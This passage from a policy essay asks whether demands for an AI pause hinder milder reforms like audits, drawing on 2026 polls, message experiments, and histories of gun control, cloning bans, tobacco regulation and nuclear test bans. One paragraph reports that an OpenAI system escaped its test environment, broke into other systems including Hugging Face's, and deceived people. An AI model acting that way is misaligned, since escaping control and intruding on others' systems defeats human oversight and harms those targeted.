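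Something like this may explain the drop in the number of self-described environmentalists. Vandeweerdt suggests that readers may have meant they were unlike the protesters in the news, not that they had stopped caring about the environment. Even so, a movement needs people who identify with it, because they tend to do its work. The researchers asked twelve colleagues which mattered more, the gain in policy support or the drop in people identifying as environmentalists. Six leaned towards policy support, one towards identification, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

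Support for the policy is the most relevant measure for the blocking claim. Extreme tactics did not reduce support for climate policies in Simpson and colleagues' experiment, and news of disruptive protests increased it in the British trial. But most people already had an opinion about climate change before these studies. Many people may first hear of AI audits in a story about someone who wants to halt AI altogether, which could make it harder for them to separate audits from a halt.

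### How many people want a pause

In 2026 polls, between a fifth and two thirds of Americans favored pausing or banning advanced AI, depending largely on the other answer options.

| Pollster and date | The choice | For a pause or ban | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
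| Public First for Politico, September | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it for the benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Data for Progress, September | Support or oppose the Sanders and Casar proposal | 68% | 25% |

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, is the most useful of these polls for comparing a pause with moderate demands. One policy in the survey was a ban on companies building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was a set of standards requiring guardrails against extreme risks, including AI that helps make bioweapons or escapes human control. Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred standards to the ban, but they preferred the ban to no regulation.

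On the earlier scale, where 0 is no rules and 10 is a halt, someone who prefers a halt to no rules has an ideal above 5, and someone who prefers audits, at 5, to a halt has an ideal below 7.5. If the institute's standards sit roughly where audits do, the typical voter's ideal is between 5 and 7.5, well above the imaginary legislator's 3. The difference could come from the wording, which presented the standards as protection from bioweapons, something that appeals to most people. It could also mean that voters want much stricter rules than lawmakers do.

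The same survey suggests that most voters who want a ban would accept less. While 21% of voters preferred a ban to standards, only 8% chose no regulation over standards. Even if everyone in that 8% also preferred a ban, another 13% of voters wanted a ban but either chose standards over no regulation or were unsure. Audits would therefore still have many possible supporters after a refusal, though campaigners would have to persuade them to write letters about a milder demand.

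Voters' answers about data centers followed a similar pattern. They preferred banning a local data center to allowing one with no AI rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data center with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38% and more voters chose the guardrails. Support for the ban could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, because a person who likes guardrails best and a ban second will choose the ban only when guardrails aren't available. Pause campaigners who worry that smaller demands will replace theirs could still cite the drop.

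The September polls, taken after a summer of alarming news about AI, found different levels of support for a pause. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar plan, and 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Public First's survey of 2,064 American adults presented both the risks and the benefits of AI, and just under half supported a pause. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 22% didn't know.

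Public First asked the same question in Canada and four European countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. American voters were more divided by party than the Data for Progress poll suggests. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favored a pause by 44% to 40%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

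Other polls suggest that many people want AI to slow down rather than stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed that September wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

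A person can hold all these views at once, but an American pause without a treaty would force a choice between them. Polls that don't mention China probably overstate how much support a domestic pause would keep once opponents began to campaign against it. People also agree easily when a question offers no alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, which is close to a conditional ban on superintelligence.

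In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found 51% support for a pause on some AI research and 70% support for regulation. Poll wording has varied too much since then to measure a trend. In June 2026, after three years of pause campaigns and three months after the data center moratorium reached Congress, voters overwhelmingly preferred standards to no regulation. That result would be surprising if those demands had badly damaged the public's opinion of moderate rules. A small loss of support could easily have gone undetected, because nobody knows what support would have been without the campaigns.

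### Tests of messages about AI

In the largest experiment on the politics of AI, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) reported that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize. Their preregistered study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read one of three versions of a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation, which promised new jobs and higher productivity, warned of job losses and worse working conditions, or mixed the two. A control group read no statement.

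The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign a petition. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the mixed statement by 4 points, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points.

Willingness to sign a petition fell by about 3 points after the optimistic or the mixed statement. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what a pause campaigner would say, made participants want more government action and had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. However, it warned about jobs, and the policy options included robot taxes and stronger regulation but not a pause. The effect on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

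A pause campaign often relies on a more frightening warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that human extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children did best. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organizations and wanted to find messages that would mobilize the public. Their result is about the reason given for a demand, so it could apply equally to an audit campaign that talks about extinction. The study also predates the summer of 2026, when a real incident gave people a concrete example.

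Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in August. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July they heard an argument that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

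By August the details of the Hugging Face incident had come out. An OpenAI system had escaped its test environment, broken into other computer systems and engaged in deception. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of its targets. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and according to the firm they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

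Engagious did not name the client who paid for the sessions. Its summary reads like advice to supporters of AI safety rules, since it sets out the message most likely to win people over. The summary gives no numbers for the change between July and August, and the firm rewrote other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the firm acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some skeptics.

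Participants in Engagious's July groups supported all six moderate policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. If these results hold more widely, voters who reject the alarming argument for a pause could still support audits. However, none of the six policies was a pause, and participants didn't hear a demand for one before judging them.

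No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing a pause demand changes support for audits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) used a method that could test this. It asked people to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals that differed in their purpose, who would write the rules, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. None of the proposals included a pause.

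A direct test could compare support for an audit bill across four groups of people. The first group would hear only about the bill. The second would first hear that a different organization had demanded a pause, and the third would also hear that Congress had voted the pause down. The fourth would hear the same as the third, except that the organization asking for audits would be the one that had asked for the pause. Comparing the first and second groups would test the radical flank effect, comparing the second and third would isolate the effect of the refusal, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much it matters who is asking. If about 70% of people support audits to begin with, reliably detecting a change of 3 percentage points would take about 3,700 people per group, or about 14,800 in total, compared with the 11,418 whom Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

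### What voters' opinions reveal about lawmakers

Even a perfect experiment on voters could miss an effect on the pivotal legislator. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading the data center moratorium in the House, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on building data centers in three states. Both are among the most left-wing politicians in the field, and within weeks the Data for Progress poll found that 72% of Democrats supported the Sanders and Casar proposal.

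They may have doubted that the support would last through a campaign, or thought a pause was bad policy. They may also have cared more about how many people would change their vote than about how many agreed. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 68,000 support a ban on superintelligence and 25,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a legislator who backs the ban gains 680 votes and loses 1,250, even though a poll would show that most voters agree with her.

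National polls also count every voter equally, while the pivotal legislator answers to one district or state. She may face a primary in which only committed party members vote, and a super PAC that has promised to spend against her. She is also better informed than the people in these experiments, who had only a short description to tell them whether two groups were allied. She may have met both groups' lobbyists and know who funds them, which could help her tell Fathom from PauseAI or give her more reasons to suspect a connection.

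## Campaigns in which a larger demand competed with a smaller reform: handguns, cloning and tobacco

Past campaigns show how legislators voted when a movement asked for a lot and a smaller reform was also on offer, which surveys of the public can't show. But they don't show whether Congress would have passed a waiting period sooner if nobody had demanded a handgun ban in the 1970s. The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because people who want to warn a movement against overreaching look for smaller reforms that failed. If 100 campaigns made a large demand and the smaller reform failed in 40 of them, a writer looking for cautionary examples would have 40 to choose from, even if the same number would have failed without the large demand.

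Case histories are better suited to narrower questions. Voting records can show whether the smaller reform ever had enough support to pass, which matters because a large demand can't have blocked a reform that was going to fail anyway. Speeches and letters show the reasons people gave for opposing the reform, and dates put an upper limit on how long the larger demand could have delayed it.

### Handguns

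Two groups founded in 1974 led the American campaign for gun control. The National Coalition to Ban Handguns wanted to prohibit nearly all private ownership of handguns. The other group, later called Handgun Control, Inc., began with the same goal and estimated that a national ban could become law within eight years, according to political scientist Kristin Goss's *Policy, Politics, and Paradox* (2004). It eventually became known for narrower aims. Goss argues that the early demand for a ban damaged the cause for decades.

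The campaigners thought smaller rules wouldn't work, because criminals would not register their guns and licensing would not stop crimes of passion by people with no record. In 1975 President Ford's administration proposed a ban on making "Saturday night specials", which were cheap, badly made handguns. The National Coalition to Ban Handguns pointed out that these were only a quarter of all handguns, and Handgun Control called Ford's bill "a disaster". Both groups preferred Representative John Conyers's bill to ban handguns, but only Conyers voted for it in its subcommittee.

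Here, supporters of the larger demand opposed the smaller reform, which could have hurt its chances even if no legislator's view of gun control had changed. But Goss does not show that Ford's bill would have passed if those supporters had backed it.

A group of mostly suburban women in Chicago instead petitioned the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban handgun ammunition as a hazardous product. They admitted that success was unlikely and said they mainly wanted to influence public opinion, much like many signatories of the 2023 letter on AI. Gun owners wrote to Congress in large numbers, and Congress passed emergency legislation that removed ammunition from the commission's control. The commission could then not set even minor safety rules for ammunition, such as warning labels. This is a clear example of a refused demand blocking smaller ones, although nobody seems to have been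 asking the commission for labels at the time.

### The votes in Massachusetts and California

In 1976 a group called People vs. Handguns collected more than 100,000 signatures to put a handgun ban on the ballot in Massachusetts, a liberal state. Voters rejected it by two to one. The group disbanded in 1978, and its leaders wrote that legislators would not support gun control, "especially after the magnitude of the handgun ban defeat".

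Their letter is the most direct testimony in the history of gun control for the blocking claim. It describes what happens when a public, lopsided defeat makes a movement look weak. They knew the legislators well, but they were also explaining why they had closed their group. They gave another reason for closing it, which was that state law prevented them from trying another ballot measure for six years, so they had little to offer donors or volunteers.

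California's campaigners tried to avoid the same mistake in 1982. Their measure, Proposition 15, let people keep the handguns they already owned if they registered them, but banned future sales. It also barred the legislature from considering a ban on existing handguns without voters' approval. The measure led by 60% to 40% in a June poll but lost by about the same margin in November.

In between, San Francisco had banned handgun possession, which made the state campaign's promise not to confiscate guns harder to believe. Gun groups spent millions of dollars encouraging that doubt. The state campaign had not asked for San Francisco's ban, but voters had reason to treat it as a sign of what gun control supporters wanted. Leicht expects opponents of AI rules to make a similar association.

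A Field poll after the vote suggested that Proposition 15 failed because of its ban on future sales, and that registration alone might have passed. If so, the campaigners lost an achievable smaller reform by asking for more. However, the respondents who said they would have accepted registration had not just heard months of advertising against a registration-only measure. Support for Proposition 15 itself fell about 20 points between June and November. In a 1996 national survey that Goss cites, 57% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that registering handguns would lead to confiscation.

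Voters in Washington State rejected a much milder measure in 1997. It would have required trigger locks and a safety license for handgun buyers, and it lost by 71% to 29%, a wider margin than the ban lost by in Massachusetts. Earlier demands for bans may have made Washington's voters suspicious, but the result shows that a modest proposal can fail badly even when no ban is on the ballot. California's reversal also suggests that the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar proposal could fall, since opponents have barely begun to campaign against it.

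### Why a national waiting period took until 1993

In 1975 the National Rifle Association (NRA) gave qualified support to a waiting period for handgun purchases. Two years later, hardliners took over the NRA and promised never again to compromise on gun control. Congress did not enact a national waiting period until the Brady Act of 1993, which required a wait of up to five days so that police could check the buyer's background. If the demand for a handgun ban caused the takeover, it may have delayed this reform by as much as 18 years.

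Goss thinks the ban campaigns played a key part. The NRA created a lobbying office in 1974 to fight what it called one of the most powerful anti-gun campaigns yet, and by September 1975 the office had raised nearly $2 million. A fundraising letter from May 1975 cited the Chicago petition against bullets as evidence that complete confiscation was close. The NRA's membership doubled to 2.4 million in the three years to 1982, when voters considered Proposition 15. Goss argues that the threat of a ban helped the NRA unite rural owners of hunting rifles, who had never cared much for handguns, with people for whom any gun was a political symbol.

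This is better evidence of lasting opposition than anything in the AI record so far. The fundraising letter named the large demand, and the same organization went on to fight small ones. But the takeover had other causes, because the NRA's old leadership had dismissed many of its employees and planned to move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado, away from politics. Eighteen years is also a high estimate of the delay, because the NRA's qualified support in 1975 did not amount to a majority in Congress, and members first introduced the Brady bill in 1987.

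In *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, a summary of her research for the Scholars Strategy Network, Goss wrote that the early campaigns for bans "backfired", but she also listed several other weaknesses. Gun control groups had few members and, unlike the NRA, could not offer them magazines or shooting facilities. Foundations were wary of funding the groups. The large women's federations that had supported gun control in the 1930s had declined.

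Campaigners for a ban also concentrated on Congress and put little effort into local chapters or state laws, so it is hard to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of demanding a ban. A group that wanted only a waiting period but had no local members might have done almost as badly. The publisher's description of *Disarmed*, Goss's book on the missing gun control movement, emphasizes this neglect of gradual change in states and towns. Later groups did turn to the states, and Gun Culture 2.0's *Kristin Goss on the No Longer Missing Movement for Gun Control* (2015) credited that approach with a successful ballot measure in Washington, which had earlier rejected trigger locks.

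Dropping the demand for a ban did not quickly restore trust. After the Massachusetts defeat, Handgun Control's leader, Pete Shields, moved the group towards smaller steps. He wrote in 1981 that all-or-nothing debates put the public off and suited the gun lobby. But the head of a smaller gun control group later complained that gun owners doubted the movement had changed its mind, because it had asked for a ban and then backed away for political reasons. In the earlier voting example, a legislator who hears a group ask for a halt becomes more suspicious of its request for audits. The handgun case suggests that her suspicion could last for years after the group changes its demand, the opposite of what door-in-the-face would predict.

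The gun control movement's largest measurable loss followed a local handgun ban. In 1981 Morton Grove, a Chicago suburb, prohibited the sale and possession of handguns, and a federal appeals court upheld the ordinance. An NRA spokesman was pleased that people who talked about moderate controls had been "exposed for the frauds they are". Hundreds of towns already had gun rules, and Goss found no evidence that these had much worried the NRA. After Morton Grove, the NRA campaigned for state laws that stopped towns from regulating guns. The share of states that left towns fully free to regulate them fell from 86% in 1979 to 22% by 2000.

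These state laws blocked many smaller local measures, but they were a response to a large demand that had succeeded, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a large demand is refused. The AI industry has also sought preemption, but largely in response to moderate state laws.

### Human cloning in Congress

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. If the method worked in humans, a doctor could place the resulting embryo in a womb to produce a baby, which is called reproductive cloning. In research cloning, a scientist would instead take stem cells from the embryo, destroying it, in the hope of treating diseases such as diabetes.

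Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to ban reproductive cloning. Opponents of abortion also wanted to ban research cloning, because it destroys embryos. The biotechnology industry and many medical researchers wanted to keep research cloning legal. Congress therefore faced a larger demand, to ban both kinds of cloning, and a smaller one, to ban only reproductive cloning, and it passed neither.

The records kept by Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, Voteview's *Key Vote 107th Congress > House > Vote 300*, NIH's *Cloning* and ProPublica's *House Vote 439* give these results:

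| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes–No | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Senate | End debate on a total ban | 42–54 | Failed (60 needed) |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Replace the total ban with a reproductive-only ban | 178–249 | Failed |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Pass the total ban | 265–162 | Passed, but the Senate never voted on it |
| June 2002 | Senate | Limit debate on an insurance bill, shutting out an amendment against patents on cloned embryos | 65–31 | Passed |
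| 27 February 2003 | House | Pass a reproductive-only ban | 174–231 | Failed |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Pass the total ban | 241–155 | Passed, but the Senate never voted on it |
| 6 June 2007 | House | Pass a reproductive-only ban | 204–213 | Failed (two thirds needed) |

The smaller reform may have had its best chance in 1998. President Clinton's bioethics commission had recommended a temporary ban on reproductive cloning, and Democratic Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy had introduced a bill to ban it. All 42 votes to end debate on the total ban came from antiabortion Republicans. After the total ban failed, nobody tried to pass the Democratic bill.

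Kennedy himself had told the Senate that there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow", because nobody could yet clone a human being. The biotechnology industry officially supported his bill but, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, did nothing to help it once the total ban was defeated. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* explains that the industry believed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, already had authority over cloning, and preferred that to a new law. So the industry may have supported a narrow ban mainly because it feared a broad one. AI companies that endorse audits could likewise lose interest after Congress rejects a ban on superintelligence, if fear of that ban was their reason for endorsing audits.

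By 2001 several people had announced plans to clone babies, and few House members still thought the danger was distant. The House considered a bill by Representative David Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. Representative James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning, for ten years, and required researchers who cloned embryos to register with the government. Twenty-five Republicans voted for the substitute and 53 Democrats voted against it, according to the American Society for Cell Biology's *House Votes to Criminalize*.

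Greenwood's substitute would have replaced Weldon's bill, so members who wanted the total ban had a good reason to vote against the substitute even if they would have accepted a narrow ban as a second choice. They could vote for the total ban minutes later, and 265 members did. The substitute's defeat therefore did not show that a majority preferred no law to a narrow one.

The Senate never voted on either policy. In late 2001, after a Massachusetts company announced that it had begun cloning human embryos, Republican Senator Sam Brownback tried to add a six-month moratorium on all cloning to a pensions bill. To protect the bill, the Senate's Democratic leader promised him a debate on cloning the next spring. By late March, both bans seemed to be a few votes short of a majority, and ending debate would have taken 60 votes.

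Supporters of research cloning then considered stricter rules for laboratories, and Brownback tested support for a moratorium in place of his permanent ban. The talks collapsed on 12 June 2002, when he refused the leader's offer to take up cloning bills without amendments. He next tried to amend an insurance bill to deny patents on cloned embryos, but the Senate blocked the amendment by limiting debate on the bill. A month later the president's new bioethics council unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning, but split 10 to 7 in favor of a four-year moratorium on research cloning.

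Refusals did lead to revised offers in this case, as bargaining models predict, but no offer was acceptable to both sides, partly because many supporters of a total ban on cloning did not see the narrow ban as a halfway point. They thought it would signal to scientists that cloning embryos for research was acceptable and would then require the destruction of those embryos, because nobody could legally implant them. On the earlier scale for AI rules, a legislator whose ideal is a halt, at 10, prefers audits at 5 to no rules at 0. But a legislator who values a total cloning ban at +4, no law at 0 and a narrow ban at −1 will vote against the narrow ban even if she has no hope of a total one.

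The 2007 vote tested this because Democrats now controlled the House, so the total ban had little chance and members could vote for the narrow ban without giving up anything larger. Only 14 Republicans supported the narrow ban, while 182 Republicans and 31 Democrats opposed it. Weldon told a reporter that "half a loaf is worse" than none, according to UPI's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* (2007). His allies made the same case in the debate, which is recorded in the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007* (2007). Joseph Pitts of Pennsylvania called the bill "a permission to clone" and objected that it would make it a crime to let a cloned embryo survive.

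Some of the opposition was about procedure. The sponsor, Diana DeGette, had introduced the bill the night before, and no committee had examined it. Republicans also said she was giving Democrats a safe vote against cloning the day before a vote on stem cell research. The bill was five votes short of even a simple majority, so it would have failed under ordinary rules. Committee hearings might have won over a few more members, but President Bush's administration threatened to veto any bill that banned reproductive cloning while allowing research cloning (Bush 2007, *Statement of Administration Policy*). While he was president, the narrow ban would have needed two thirds of both chambers.

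The cloning case clearly shows a popular reform failing alongside a larger demand, but it is weaker evidence that the demand caused the failure. Antiabortion groups asked for a total ban because they objected to killing embryos, and they opposed the narrow ban because they believed it endorsed the killing. They would have opposed it even if they had never asked for a total ban, and Bush would still have had reason to veto it.

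State laws support this reading. By April 2006, 13 states prohibited reproductive cloning. Six of them clearly banned research cloning too, while California and New Jersey explicitly allowed it. A total ban could pass where its supporters had the votes to enact it, and the smaller reform could pass where they didn't have the votes to block it. In Congress, each side had enough votes to block the other, and Congress has never banned either kind of cloning.

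Pause campaigners could block audits in the same way if they came to believe audits made dangerous development respectable. But supporters of a total cloning ban had a House majority and an ally in the White House. Supporters of an AI pause are far weaker in Congress, so their opposition would matter only in a close vote. PauseAI also says its supporters could back other policies, whereas Weldon's allies considered the smaller reform morally wrong.

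### Human cloning at the United Nations

Diplomats repeated much the same argument over a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed an international ban on reproductive cloning, which nearly all of the UN's 191 member states supported. The United States, Costa Rica and about 50 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning, as did the Roman Catholic Church. Britain, China, Japan and others wanted each country to set its own rules on research cloning.

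By November 2003 the UN's legal committee had two drafts (UN News, 2003). Costa Rica and 44 other countries proposed a total ban on human cloning. Belgium and 13 co-sponsors tried to compromise by proposing a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning only. Each country would have had to control research cloning too, but could choose between a ban, a moratorium and regulation.

The committee did not vote on either draft. On 6 November Iran, speaking for a group of Islamic countries, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The United Nations reported that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), 17 countries were absent. A vote against the motion from any one of them would have produced a tie.

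Costa Rica then lobbied the full General Assembly to vote on its total ban. In December it found that it lacked the votes and settled for shortening the delay to one year, CBS News reported. The British representative was "profoundly disappointed" that countries had tried to overturn the committee's decision.

Both drafts returned in 2004, and neither side gave way. On 19 November the committee avoided another close vote by dropping the treaty. It took up an Italian proposal for a non-binding declaration instead, and a working group negotiated the text in February 2005. The committee approved the declaration by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it in March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

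Belgium said it would not be bound by a text approved by so small a margin, and Singapore complained that people determined to ban research cloning had hijacked the debate, according to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*. Supporters of a total ban got a broad declaration with no legal force instead of a narrower treaty that would have bound the countries that joined it.

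The smaller reform was more achievable at the UN than in Congress, because no president could veto it and Belgium's draft did not require any country to permit research cloning. European countries had already shown that such an agreement was possible. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened for signature a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings. It let each country define "human being" for itself, which left the status of embryos to national law. Four years of negotiation at the UN produced no treaty, and there is still none.

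A pause treaty could divide governments in a similar way. Suppose almost every government agrees that no developer should release an AI system that can help make biological weapons, while a smaller group also wants to halt all frontier training. If that group refuses to sign anything narrower, the negotiations could end in a nonbinding declaration instead of a treaty, as they did for cloning. The smaller group could avoid this risk by signing the narrower treaty while still asking for a halt.

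### Tobacco

American anti-tobacco campaigners split over what they should give up. In June 1997 the largest cigarette companies announced a proposed national settlement with a group of state attorneys general, who were suing them over the cost of treating smokers. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and allow the FDA to regulate tobacco, with some restrictions. In return, smokers would lose the right to bring class actions or collect punitive damages for the companies' past conduct, and a yearly cap would limit what the companies paid to people who sued them. Only Congress could grant these protections, so the deal needed a new law.

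Matthew Myers, a lawyer for what became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, had taken part in the negotiations. Some health organizations, including the American Cancer Society, were willing to consider limits on lawsuits as part of a strong bill, while others, including the American Lung Association, opposed any limits. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, criticized the deal as too weak.

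Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, wrote a bill that was tougher than the proposed settlement. It raised the payments to $516 billion and dropped the ban on class actions, but kept a yearly cap on damages. His committee approved it 19 to 1 on 1 April 1998. A week later the companies abandoned the negotiations, then spent about $40 million on advertising that attacked the bill, largely as a tax increase. In May the Senate voted against keeping the cap. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three fewer than necessary, and the bill failed.

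That November the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion. The settlement ended billboard advertising and the use of cartoon characters, but the states couldn't give a federal agency authority over tobacco. The FDA had claimed that authority under existing law in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the law didn't grant it. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, 11 years after McCain's bill failed.

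Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who had campaigned against smoking for decades, blamed the movement for much of this delay. In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), he argued that it had wasted a historic opportunity because too many of its leaders treated concessions on lawsuits as a betrayal and attacked Myers for negotiating. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and a leading opponent of the deal, disagreed. He thought lawsuits had forced the companies to negotiate, and that campaigners should not give up their best weapon for a law written in Congress, where the companies were strongest.

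The order of events fits poorly with Pertschuk's explanation. The companies withdrew in April, while the bill still contained a cap on damages, and the Senate turned against the cap only afterwards. He could reply that a united movement would have supported something closer to the original deal, which the companies might have accepted. But even with three more votes in the Senate, the bill would still have had to pass the House, whose Republican leaders disliked it. Campaigners could have won FDA regulation in 1998 only by keeping the companies in the deal and winning over the House, and nobody knows whether they could have done so.

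Holding out improved the offer for a while. Between June 1997 and April 1998 the payments rose by 40% and the ban on class actions disappeared, but then the talks broke down. The tobacco campaigners had taken roughly the same risk as the legislator in the bargaining example, who refuses one bill in the hope of a better one and may end up with nothing. Groups that want AI audits face a similar decision about the FRONTIER Act, which offers federal audits in exchange for overriding state laws, and they would face it even if nobody had asked for a pause.

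Glantz could point out that campaigners eventually got FDA regulation through the 2009 law without conceding the protection from lawsuits demanded in 1997. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends partly on how many lives earlier regulation would have saved. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year at the time, so preventing 1% of those deaths in each of the 11 years would have saved about 44,000 people. The true number would probably have been smaller at first, because a new regulator needs time to write rules and most smokers who die have been smoking for decades. Those lives have to be weighed against the compensation that smokers won in court and any changes the companies made because they feared being sued, which are even harder to count.

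## Campaigns that advanced by steps: nuclear weapons, GM crops, marriage and climate

Many anti-tobacco campaigners held out against a partial win in 1998, and federal regulation took another 11 years. Other movements accepted partial wins and kept asking for more. Their histories bear on pause campaigners' fear that a small win uses up the pressure for a large one. They also bear on the blocking claim, because several of these movements had first asked for something larger and been turned down. These cases are probably biased in the opposite direction from the handgun and cloning cases, because people who recommend patience tend to pick movements that eventually won.

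### The ban on nuclear tests

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the fallout spread widely. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. Campaigners wanted an end to all tests, and the three governments spent years negotiating over a complete ban. They suspended testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later, according to the Atomic Archive's short history *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

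The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering two or three. That August the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

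The demand for a complete ban did not prevent the partial one, but may have delayed it. In 1959, President Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected the proposal on the grounds that other tests would continue. If that was his real reason, holding out for the complete ban allowed up to four more years of fallout. However, the party holding out was a government rather than a campaign group, and it may have had other reasons.

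It is harder to say whether the partial ban then delayed the full one. The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements shrink when governments seem able to manage a problem, even if they haven't solved it. Fallout in milk had given ordinary families a personal reason to care about testing, and the treaty largely removed that reason. Underground testing then increased (Gerber 2023, *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*). This was partly because President Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising a vigorous program of underground tests. Governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, 33 years later, and it has still not entered into force.

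But a complete ban was probably not available in 1963. The Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides. A complete ban could easily have lost that many, because it would have ended underground tests too. From 1965, the Vietnam War also drew peace activists away from campaigning against nuclear weapons. Defenders of the treaty add that it led to others. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* credits it with showing that arms control was feasible, and lists the later agreements that helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500. Those agreements might have come anyway, since both superpowers had strong reasons to limit the cost and danger of their competition. The partial ban probably did weaken the campaign for a full one, but most of the 33-year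 delay seems to have been due to the Cold War.

The treaty covered the tests that other countries could detect without inspections, and testing moved underground, where the public would not notice it. Similarly, if an AI law required approval only before a model's public release, developers could keep their most capable systems for internal use, where fewer people would see what those systems did. An audit law that covered internal use would avoid this, but it would need the kind of access that the Soviets refused.

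### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze is the closest historical parallel to the demand for an AI pause. In 1980 American activists called on the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side verifying the other's compliance. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history of the movement, cites a September 1981 Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans saw nuclear war as a real possibility.

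*Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) gives the best-informed account of what followed, but it is partisan. Cortright is a scholar of peace movements who helped lead the antinuclear group SANE in the 1980s. He reports that polls showed at least 70% support for the freeze, that a million people marched to Central Park in June 1982, and that more than 11 million voted for the freeze in local and state referendums that year.

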